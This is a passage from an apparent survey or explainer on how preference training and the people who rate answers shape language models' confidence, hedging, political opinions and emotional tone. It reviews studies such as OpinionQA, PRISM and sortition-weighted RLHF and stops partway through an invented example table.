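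A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. If the model gave every answer 73% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better. The score is 0.18 before training and 0.21 after, compared with 0.20 for a constant confidence of 73%.

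All this works on a closed model, because the evaluator can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. The probabilities a model assigns to its own words also measure its confidence, but they can differ from the percentage it states. Users see only what the model writes, so a bias in tone should show up first in its stated confidence and its wording.

### Counting hedges

Most answers contain no percentage, but an evaluator can count expressions of doubt (hedges) and certainty (boosters). *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides a list of both. The hedges include "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and the boosters include "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly". A match doesn't count if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears among the three preceding tokens. Comparing the counts for the reference model and the trained model on the same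 prompts shows whether preference training removed hedges.

The count should distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because a model that hedges less may know more. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports 2023 tests of nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on multiple-choice questions. Most of the prompts asked for some expression of certainty or reasoning. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

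Without such a prompt, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. People treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game, 25 participants relied on an AI's answer about 90% of the time, whether it began with a booster or with a neutral phrase like "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. An evaluator who counts only boosters would therefore miss most of the confidence that users perceive. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated auditor that searches for topics on which a model states contested claims without a single hedge.

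Marker counts from different languages are not comparable. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that boosters made up 80% of GPT-4o's markers in Mandarin but only 42% in English, while most markers in Japanese were hedges. These differences broadly follow the norms of each language, so they are weak evidence about raters.

### Confidence in recent models

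The models in these older studies are long out of date, but overconfidence persists in newer ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated guesser despite reasonable accuracy. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

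Confidence can also be informative on unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt 87 of them. Its predictions ranked a success above a failure about 71% of the time. A model can rank its chances well and still overestimate all of them.

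Neither result shows where the confidence came from. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their finished assistants on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer. The assistants gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as the base models did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.8 to 26.2 points.

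Some of that increase depends on the question format. Huang and colleagues also tested three of the assistants with the same plain prompts as the base models, without the usual chat format. The table shows the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Base | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
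| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence. Yet dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. One possible reason is that the chat format marks an answer as the model's own, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that tuned models are overconfident when judging their own answers.

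The measure may also contribute. Huang and colleagues measure confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If a model gives a name a probability of 50% and writes nothing else, its measured confidence is 50%. If it puts the same name in a sentence with nine nearly certain words, its measured confidence is 93%. An assistant that answers in full sentences could therefore appear more confident of a fact than a base model that is equally unsure.

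### Other ways to learn a sure tone

There is good evidence that preference training can reward confidence. Fein and colleagues found that all the reward models they tested scored a wrong answer stated directly higher than a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models scored answers higher with a high confidence score attached than with a low one. Zhou and colleagues report that human raters' choices were also biased against uncertainty.

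But supervised fine-tuning may produce the same confident tone before preference training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that training on example answers made models overconfident, whichever set of examples was used. A model that learns to imitate firm answers to questions it can't answer may learn to sound confident even when it lacks the knowledge.

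*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) seems to contradict this. It trained Qwen3 4B Instruct in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning on examples gave good calibration (an ECE of 3.4 points), while reinforcement learning and DPO gave worse calibration. However, the training data covered the benchmark tasks and included exercises in judging one's own answers, and the example answers came from the model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning data rarely has these properties, so both results may be right.

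Automatic grading can reward confident guesses without any rater being involved. If a program gives 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting doubt earns nothing, so training will favour the guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score answers this way. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes worse calibration as a known effect of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, a method now used to train many reasoning models.

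Comparing checkpoints can help separate these causes. Huang and colleagues report that both supervised fine-tuning and preference training contributed in the Llama 3.1 8B family: fine-tuning narrowed the model's range of likely answers, and preference training then widened the top answer's lead over the others, even when that answer was wrong.

A rater who knows that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott is right to prefer a plain "Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe Nouakchott". The preference for firm answers becomes a bias when it is just as strong for wrong answers. An evaluator can test for this with counterfactual pairs, where both versions give the same wrong answer and only one admits doubt. Unlike a check of the model's accuracy, this experiment should use participants who don't know the answer and have as little time to look it up as raters do.

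## Political opinions: comparing answers with public surveys

Questions about gun laws or immigration have no answer key, but an evaluator can compare a model's answers with those in a public opinion survey. The comparison shows which people answer as the model does, not whether the model is right. Because surveys also record respondents' age, education, income and politics, evaluators can use them to look for traces of raters. If a model answers like young graduates, for example, young graduates may have rated its answers.

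Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's nationwide US panel. For each question, they calculated how the panel answered as a whole and how each of 60 demographic groups answered, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

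### One question by hand

The evaluator gives the model a question with lettered options and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token, or estimates it by asking many times. The evaluator then drops any option to refuse and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. This table shows invented percentages for a question about how much some issue worries you.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
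|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Group G | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Group H | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Santurkar and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the probability by one option counts as 1. Moving an answer from "a great deal" to "not at all" therefore costs three times as much as moving it to "a fair amount". For ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The model's running totals are 70%, 90% and 95%, and group G's are 40%, 70% and 90%. The gaps are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.55. The score for one question is

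similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

This gives 1 − 0.55 / 3 = 0.82 for group G and 0.48 for group H. Averaging over all the questions gives the model's similarity to each group.

A preference-trained model's similarity to a group can fall just because the model has become more certain, even when it has moved towards the group's most common view. For example, a model with no leaning, giving each option 25%, would score 0.83 with group G, slightly more than the model in the table, while a model that always gave G's most common answer would score only 0.67.

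### Sixty groups of Americans

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The table shows similarity scores for two base models and two that the companies had tuned with human feedback.

| Respondents | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
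| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

The base models' answers came closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes. The answers from OpenAI's tuned models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy respondents. But text-davinci-003 was less similar to liberals than davinci was, and liberals ranked first for it only because its similarity to conservatives fell further.

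Much of the general fall probably reflects how certain the model's answers were. For most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, which no group of real Democrats would match. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each group's most common answers in the same way, the model's answers were close to those of liberals and moderates. The lean also varied by topic, with text-davinci-003 closer to conservatives on religion.

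AI21's tuned model still came closest to moderates, so tuning with human feedback does not always produce a liberal model. These are also not clean comparisons of one model before and after preference training. Santurkar and colleagues classified the models using what the companies had made public, and they warn that some of those classified as base models may also have had instruction training.

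Santurkar and colleagues then compared the results with what OpenAI had published about the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. The results broadly fit this profile. Almost none of the contractors were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups whose opinions the models matched worst. But this was true of all nine models, including the base models, which no rater had influenced. The researchers say they can't conclude that the survey reveals the raters, because OpenAI did not disclose who rated answers for its commercial models.

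### Comparing countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States, so it has no group to represent raters who live elsewhere. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options.

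Anthropic researchers tested one of their company's own models and found that its answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On a single question, however, the model could still be far from all of them. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

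Anthropic knew that the people who rated the model's answers for helpfulness were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. One might guess this from the survey results, but most of the pretraining text was in English, which could also have made the model's answers resemble those of North Americans.

Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF. If the model's opinions came from the raters, more training on the raters' choices should make its opinions more like theirs. The researchers were surprised to find that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's resembled. This is the most direct evidence against the rater explanation in either study, though they report it in a footnote and give no figures.

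### The same question in other words

These comparisons assume that a model's multiple-choice answers reflect what it would tell a user. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that gave language models the test used prompts designed to force a choice. Without such a prompt, five of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested picked an option at most once. Models usually replied that they had no personal opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides.

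Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition more than doubled its distance from the centre on both the economic and social scales. That shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. But both models in the experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, so their political direction was more stable than their exact position.

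Röttger and colleagues then asked both models to write short opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed the other way. This suggests that the format encourages agreement or disagreement, whatever the politics of the proposition. Most of the changes on economic questions were to the right, so the multiple-choice test had made both models look more left-wing than their writing did.

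Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations where people use them, varying the prompts, and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested. Later studies followed this advice to different degrees. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the forced choices because they make large comparisons practical, and presents its results only as positions on the compass. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used free-text answers instead of multiple choice. They collected five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

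Bladon and Bent (*It's the Humans, Not the Data*, 2026) kept the forced choice but added controls. They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked seven base models and the corresponding assistants which side had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably and swapped the order of the countries. A model with a real preference should reverse its answer when the question is reversed. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed that test reliably enough to keep.

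The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was neutral towards China. The assistant version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1 in a forced choice. When Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning first, the odds fell to about 2 to 1, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Another Chinese assistant, GLM 4, was near neutral in the forced choice but leaned strongly against China after reasoning. For six of the seven assistants, the probabilities leaned the same way in both tests, but the size of a lean in one test is not a reliable guide to its size in the other.

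Rescaling can also hide a base model's failure to answer the question. The base version of Mistral 7B gave the two answer letters a combined probability of 0.04% in English, yet rescaling still produces percentages that look like an opinion. An evaluator should therefore report the options' combined probability before rescaling.

### From resemblance to raters

Suppose that an assistant's political answers resemble those of liberal graduates in every format. This is strong evidence that liberal graduates rated its answers only if the resemblance is much less likely with other raters. As an invented example, if 90% of assistants rated by liberal graduates show the resemblance, but so do 70% of those rated by others, then finding it raises the probability that liberal graduates were the raters from 50% to only 56%. The resemblance could easily be common with other raters, since many developers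 pretrain on similar web text and ask for similar behaviour.

When groups are ranked by how closely their answers match the model's, one will come first even if none resembles the raters. Liberal, educated and wealthy respondents also give overlapping answers, so a shift towards one group makes the model more similar to the others. The survey can't show which of these traits the raters had, if any.

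Experiments that train models on judgments from raters in a single country can measure how often such a resemblance comes from the raters. Other experiments have removed raters' opinions from the training, or kept the comparisons fixed while changing the base model.

### A political lean from true and false statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models for political bias. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models trained on standard preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. An auditor who saw these scores might well have suspected that the lean came from the raters' own political views.

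The researchers then trained new reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect statements, using four datasets of everyday facts, science questions and similar material. The base models came in three sizes and had no earlier training on human preferences. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the reward model still scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

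Political material in the factual datasets does not explain this lean. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training. They also checked whether style could be responsible. For example, if both false statements and right-leaning ones contained more negations, a reward model might learn to penalize negation. A simple model given only short word sequences reproduced the lean for the dataset of machine-written facts but did not clearly match it for the other three.

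Fulay and colleagues do not establish the source of the lean, but they suggest that the models may have learned during pretraining which topics are politicized. The lean varied by topic, with both kinds of reward model favouring left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, and right-leaning ones on taxes. The test statements may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 Turbo may have written more plausible ones for one side.

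The experiment doesn't rule out that raters added to the lean of the three ordinary reward models. But a reward model can evidently develop a left lean from data in which nobody chose between political opinions, so a left lean alone is weak evidence about raters' politics.

### Love and freedom

A reward model may inherit broader values from the language model it is built on, as it may inherit a preference for bold text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests this with prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

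Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about personal achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models, including versions that had only been pretrained, assigned to these words.

They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using the same comparisons and all the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models trained from Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones even after 100,000. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that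 team used a training method that may preserve more of the starting model.

Differences between raters can't explain why the Llama and Gemma models differ in these experiments, because both learned from the same raters' choices. So if two companies' assistants express different values, an evaluator can't infer that the companies hired different kinds of raters. The experiments are less informative about a lean that all models share, because identical preference data could still cause it. They also concern broad values, and a preference for "freedom" is hard to place on a left–right scale.

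### How often raters saw opposing opinions

The studies disagree about when political leanings first appear. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report that the political stances in open models' training data correlate strongly with the models' own stances, which were already present in most base models. Bladon and Bent found that most of their base models were close to neutral, and that later training shifted the answers in the direction associated with the developer's country or region for six of the seven developers. With so few developers, that result could be chance (p = 0.125). Both findings may be right because, as Bladon and Bent accept, a base model may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal.

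As with Llama Base and Instruct, comparing only the first and last models can't show which later stage caused the shift. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks biases in general across the published stages of OLMo 3 7B. Supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the biases' total share, and DPO and later reinforcement learning increased it further.

Bhatia and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could measure each stage's effect on opinions. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two public datasets. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which contains machine-written examples, left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. In each case the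 model moved towards the stance most common in its training examples.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets, hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback, and describe its effect as minimal. That seems fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, but less so for climate change, where reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points and SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 27. An AI judge made the choices in UltraFeedback, so even these shifts are not evidence of human raters' politics.

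The effects are small because, in most pairs in both collections, the chosen and rejected answers took much the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. A rater choosing between two neutral answers about immigration can't express even a strong view on immigration.

To test the effect of a real contrast, Bhatia and colleagues generated supportive and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and marked the same side as preferred every time. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Reinforcement learning at its usual penalty changed support by no more than two points in either direction, although a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

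Raters could therefore give a model political opinions if they regularly compared answers that took opposite sides and the developer used a training method that responds to the difference between them. The large companies don't publish their comparisons, so outsiders don't know how often this happens there.

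## Training on known groups of raters and searching for traces of them

An evaluator who starts from the opinions in a model's outputs has to guess who rated its answers. An experimenter can instead choose the raters, train a model on their judgments and look for traces of them in what it writes. If the traces are faint even when the raters are known, an outsider has little chance of finding them. Clear traces would help the outsider only if nothing else produces similar ones.

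Ideally, two groups would judge the same pairs of answers, and the experimenter would train one copy of a model on each group's choices, with identical settings. The experimenter would also split one group in half and train a copy on each half's choices, because any two sets of choices produce slightly different models. This requires a record of who made each choice, which few public datasets include.

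### PRISM, a collection with known raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the exceptions in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from 75 countries. Participants completed a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models. They opened each conversation by typing a prompt, then saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

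The collection contains 68,371 scored answers from 21 models and links each answer to its rater's pseudonym and survey. An experimenter can turn the scores into comparisons. If a rater scored one answer 80 and another answer to the same prompt 60, the first counts as chosen and the second as rejected.

Kirk and colleagues did not tell participants what makes a good answer, so differences between groups can't come from different instructions. They also asked the models to write no more than 50 words, which limits the influence of length. But participants chose their own topics. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, and older participants asked more about elections and travel. A model trained on American ratings may therefore differ from one trained on Chilean ratings because of what people asked, even if both groups like the same answers.

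Some groups seemed to prefer different models. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. But rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied a lot, so part of these shifts may be noise.

Knowing a rater's country does little to improve predictions of their individual choices. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), a general reward model predicted PRISM choices in seven countries with an average accuracy of 62.55%, and the best method of adapting it to each country reached 63.01%. Accuracy rose from 51.64% to at most 53.55% for Mexico, and from 63.64% to at most 64.07% for Chile. Better methods or more data might reveal larger differences, but these results suggest a model trained on one country's choices would learn little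 that is specific to that country.

Raters have consistent habits, but these may vary more between individuals than between groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that language models could not learn to predict people's judgments of texts from demographic details alone. They did much better when given examples of how the same person had rated other texts.

### Four countries, 600 comparisons each

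Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford used PRISM to test whether a model can absorb its raters' culture from everyday conversations. They describe the experiment in posts on the forum LessWrong, including *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*. They removed political and value-laden conversations and kept about 600 comparisons each from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train four copies of the small, half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

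To look for traces of the raters' opinions, they compared the four models' answers on GlobalOpinionQA with the survey responses from each country. All four models were closest to American and British respondents, with a similarity of about 0.74, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chileans and Mexicans. No model was reliably closer than the others to opinion in its own raters' country, and the British model matched American opinion slightly better than the American model did. An outsider relying on this comparison would have guessed American or British raters for all four models and been wrong about two.

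The posts also compare the style of the American and British models' answers to 30 neutral prompts, using 22 measures. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. These were the only differences whose 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, and each was less than 0.3 standard deviations. If the raters' country made no difference, three or more of 22 independent measures would still pass that test about 10% of the time. The posts don't report a comparison between two models trained on raters from the same country, which would show how much punctuation varies from one training run to the next.

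A classifier given the 22 measures distinguished American from British answers with 52.67% accuracy, plus or minus 9.57 points, where guessing gives 50%. If the true accuracy were 52.67% and the errors were independent, an outsider could pool about 950 answers and the majority verdict would be right 95% of the time. If the true accuracy were 50%, pooling would not help. The classifier also learned from labelled answers by both models, whereas an outsider rarely has a second model that differs only in its raters.

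These results are weak evidence by themselves. LessWrong automatically rejected the posts under a rule against text that a language model wrote or heavily assisted. That rejection isn't a judgment of the experiment, but the authors themselves call their work preliminary and say the tiny model and small datasets may be why they found so little.

A rough calculation supports the view that the dataset was too small to reveal a modest difference between countries. Suppose Americans choose answers with some feature 53% of the time and Britons 50%. With 600 comparisons per country, each between answers that differ only in that feature, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the difference itself. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 4,400 comparisons per country. Many of the choices were also weak evidence of a preference, because the experiment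 accepted any pair whose scores differed by at least 2 points out of 100.

Opinions might still spread through comparisons of unrelated text under other conditions. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) studies this by having an AI judge that is biased towards a particular animal choose between number sequences written by a neutral model.

### Different groups, one set of answers

Using a shared set of answers removes the problem of raters choosing their own topics. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers from one pool of 1,761, all about gender. Each participant rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

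Men rated answers as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, as did Black participants compared with White participants. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings, comparing women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. They repeated this with seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

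The table sets the effects of the raters' group beside those of two decisions that a developer makes about the same ratings.

| Change in the training data | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point one | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
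| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

This is better evidence than the four-country experiment that raters' backgrounds can affect a model. The group differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models, but not all were large relative to the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, so the difference between liberal and conservative raters is substantial by comparison.

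An outsider who found a model unusually free of toxic language couldn't infer that its raters were women. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote affected toxicity more than twice as much as the raters' gender did, and a developer could keep every rating from any group of raters.

The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. Its judgments of toxicity and emotional awareness matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but the experts may share one group's idea of a caring answer. If conservatives value a different kind of answer, a model could learn their preferences well and score lower as a result. The higher score for the model trained on liberals' ratings therefore shows that the two models differ, but not that one learned more from its raters.

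Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover between qualities. For example, the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness. This is consistent with the Stanford experiment, which found no own-country advantage and whose training conversations also had little to do with its test questions. An evaluator looking for traces of raters should therefore test the kinds of judgment the raters made, if anything about their work is public.

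Even within a group, raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. A model trained on women's ratings learns an average of many conflicting judgments, and most women in the study would not fully agree with that average.

### Choosing raters by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) studied what happens when the raters resemble the general population. Sortition is selection by lottery, which citizens' assemblies use to pick their members. Sana and colleagues set quotas for seven traits of US adults, including age, education and religion. An algorithm then constructed a lottery over panels of 145 PRISM raters, where each panel approximately met every quota. It chose a lottery that gave the rater least likely to be selected the highest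 possible chance.

One model learned only from a single panel drawn by lottery. Another learned from all 1,394 raters with usable comparisons, with each rater weighted in proportion to their chance of selection. Suppose a pool has eight young raters and two old ones, and a panel needs two of each. Each young rater has a 25% chance of selection and each old rater is certain to be selected, so an old rater counts four times as much as a young one. The two age groups then have equal influence overall.

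In general, if k is the panel size, πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the average training loss on that rater's comparisons, then

average loss over all possible panels = (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / k

The right-hand side is the loss that weighted training minimizes. Weighting all the raters therefore minimizes a panel's training loss, averaged over every panel the lottery might draw.

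Sana and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Base by DPO in four ways and compared the resulting models with the original base model. They tested the models on 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The last column of the table shows how many of the other four models each model outranked, on average.

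| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| One panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on all raters equally, the panel model won 61.8% of the time and the weighted model 52.0%. The models ranked in the same order in versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the advantage of weighting grew with model size. Changing whose ratings count can evidently change the answers, but even a judge that saw all the answers side by side barely detected the weighted model's advantage.

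Something besides demographics probably contributed to the panel model's lead, although Sana and colleagues credit representativeness for the gains. Weighted training and panel training are meant to produce the same balance of raters on average, yet their win rates differ by almost 10 points. The researchers trained on only one panel, so the lead may be partly due to a lucky draw. The panel model also made about 20 passes through its comparisons, while the models trained on all raters made two.

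The researchers noticed that the panel model's weights had changed more during training, so they retrained it with fewer steps until the changes were similar. It still ranked first, but even then it had gone through its data about 12 times, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of repetition. Training on 145 raters drawn at random, with no quotas, would help separate the effect of a small dataset from that of a representative one. In the comparison between weighted and ordinary training, part of the two-point advantage may come from how raters are counted. The weighted version first gives each rater's comparisons the same total influence, while ordinary training counts every comparison equally, so prolific raters count more.

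The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US sample, and 27 came from the British one. As a group, the members matched US adults in age, education and the other listed traits, but many had never lived with US gun laws or health insurance, which can affect an opinion more than age does.

An outsider could run the same questions and rankings on any set of closed models. The result would show which model best fits the public's principles in the judge's opinion, but a high rank could come from the developer's instructions as easily as from a representative group of raters.

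### The rater-stress hypothesis

Unlike age and nationality, a rater's fatigue and distress change during work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained psychological strain changes which answers a rater prefers. They suspect that strained raters favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotions and delay any advice. They draw on research suggesting that people use their own mood as information when making judgments, and that distress makes people seek comfort and closeness.

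Strain could affect the comparisons in two ways. People who label violent or abusive material for safety filters may later compare chatbot answers for the same contractor while still distressed. Raters may also read accounts of abuse or suicide in the prompts whose answers they compare. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. Little is known about how often content moderators also rate answers, or whether preference rating is comparably stressful.

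Their proposed audit needs only a model's text. The evaluator assembles 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories:

- trauma, such as grief or abuse
- loneliness and lost relationships
- neutral requests for information
- cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, such as a user who mentions suicidal thoughts

The model answers each prompt at least five times with the same system prompt, which gives at least 1,000 answers. A second run without the system prompt shows how much the tone depends on it.

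A classifier then labels sentences that validate the user's feelings, ask a question or redirect the user towards advice or other help. The main ratio is

validation-to-redirection ratio = (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

A reply with three validating sentences and one suggestion to see a counsellor scores 4 / 2 = 2. A reply with one validating sentence and five pieces of advice scores 2 / 6 = 0.33. A similar ratio compares validation with questions. The evaluator also measures how early validation appears, how often the model hedges and how much it sounds like a therapist. On the borderline prompts, the evaluator also counts refusals and separates formulaic ones from those that offer comfort.

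### Why a rise in one category says more

Many things can make a model warmer, such as developers asking for a friendly tone or unstressed raters liking one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore look for an interaction between prompt category and model, meaning that the difference between categories changes from one model to another. This table gives invented averages for the validation-to-redirection ratio.

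| | Distress prompts | Neutral prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
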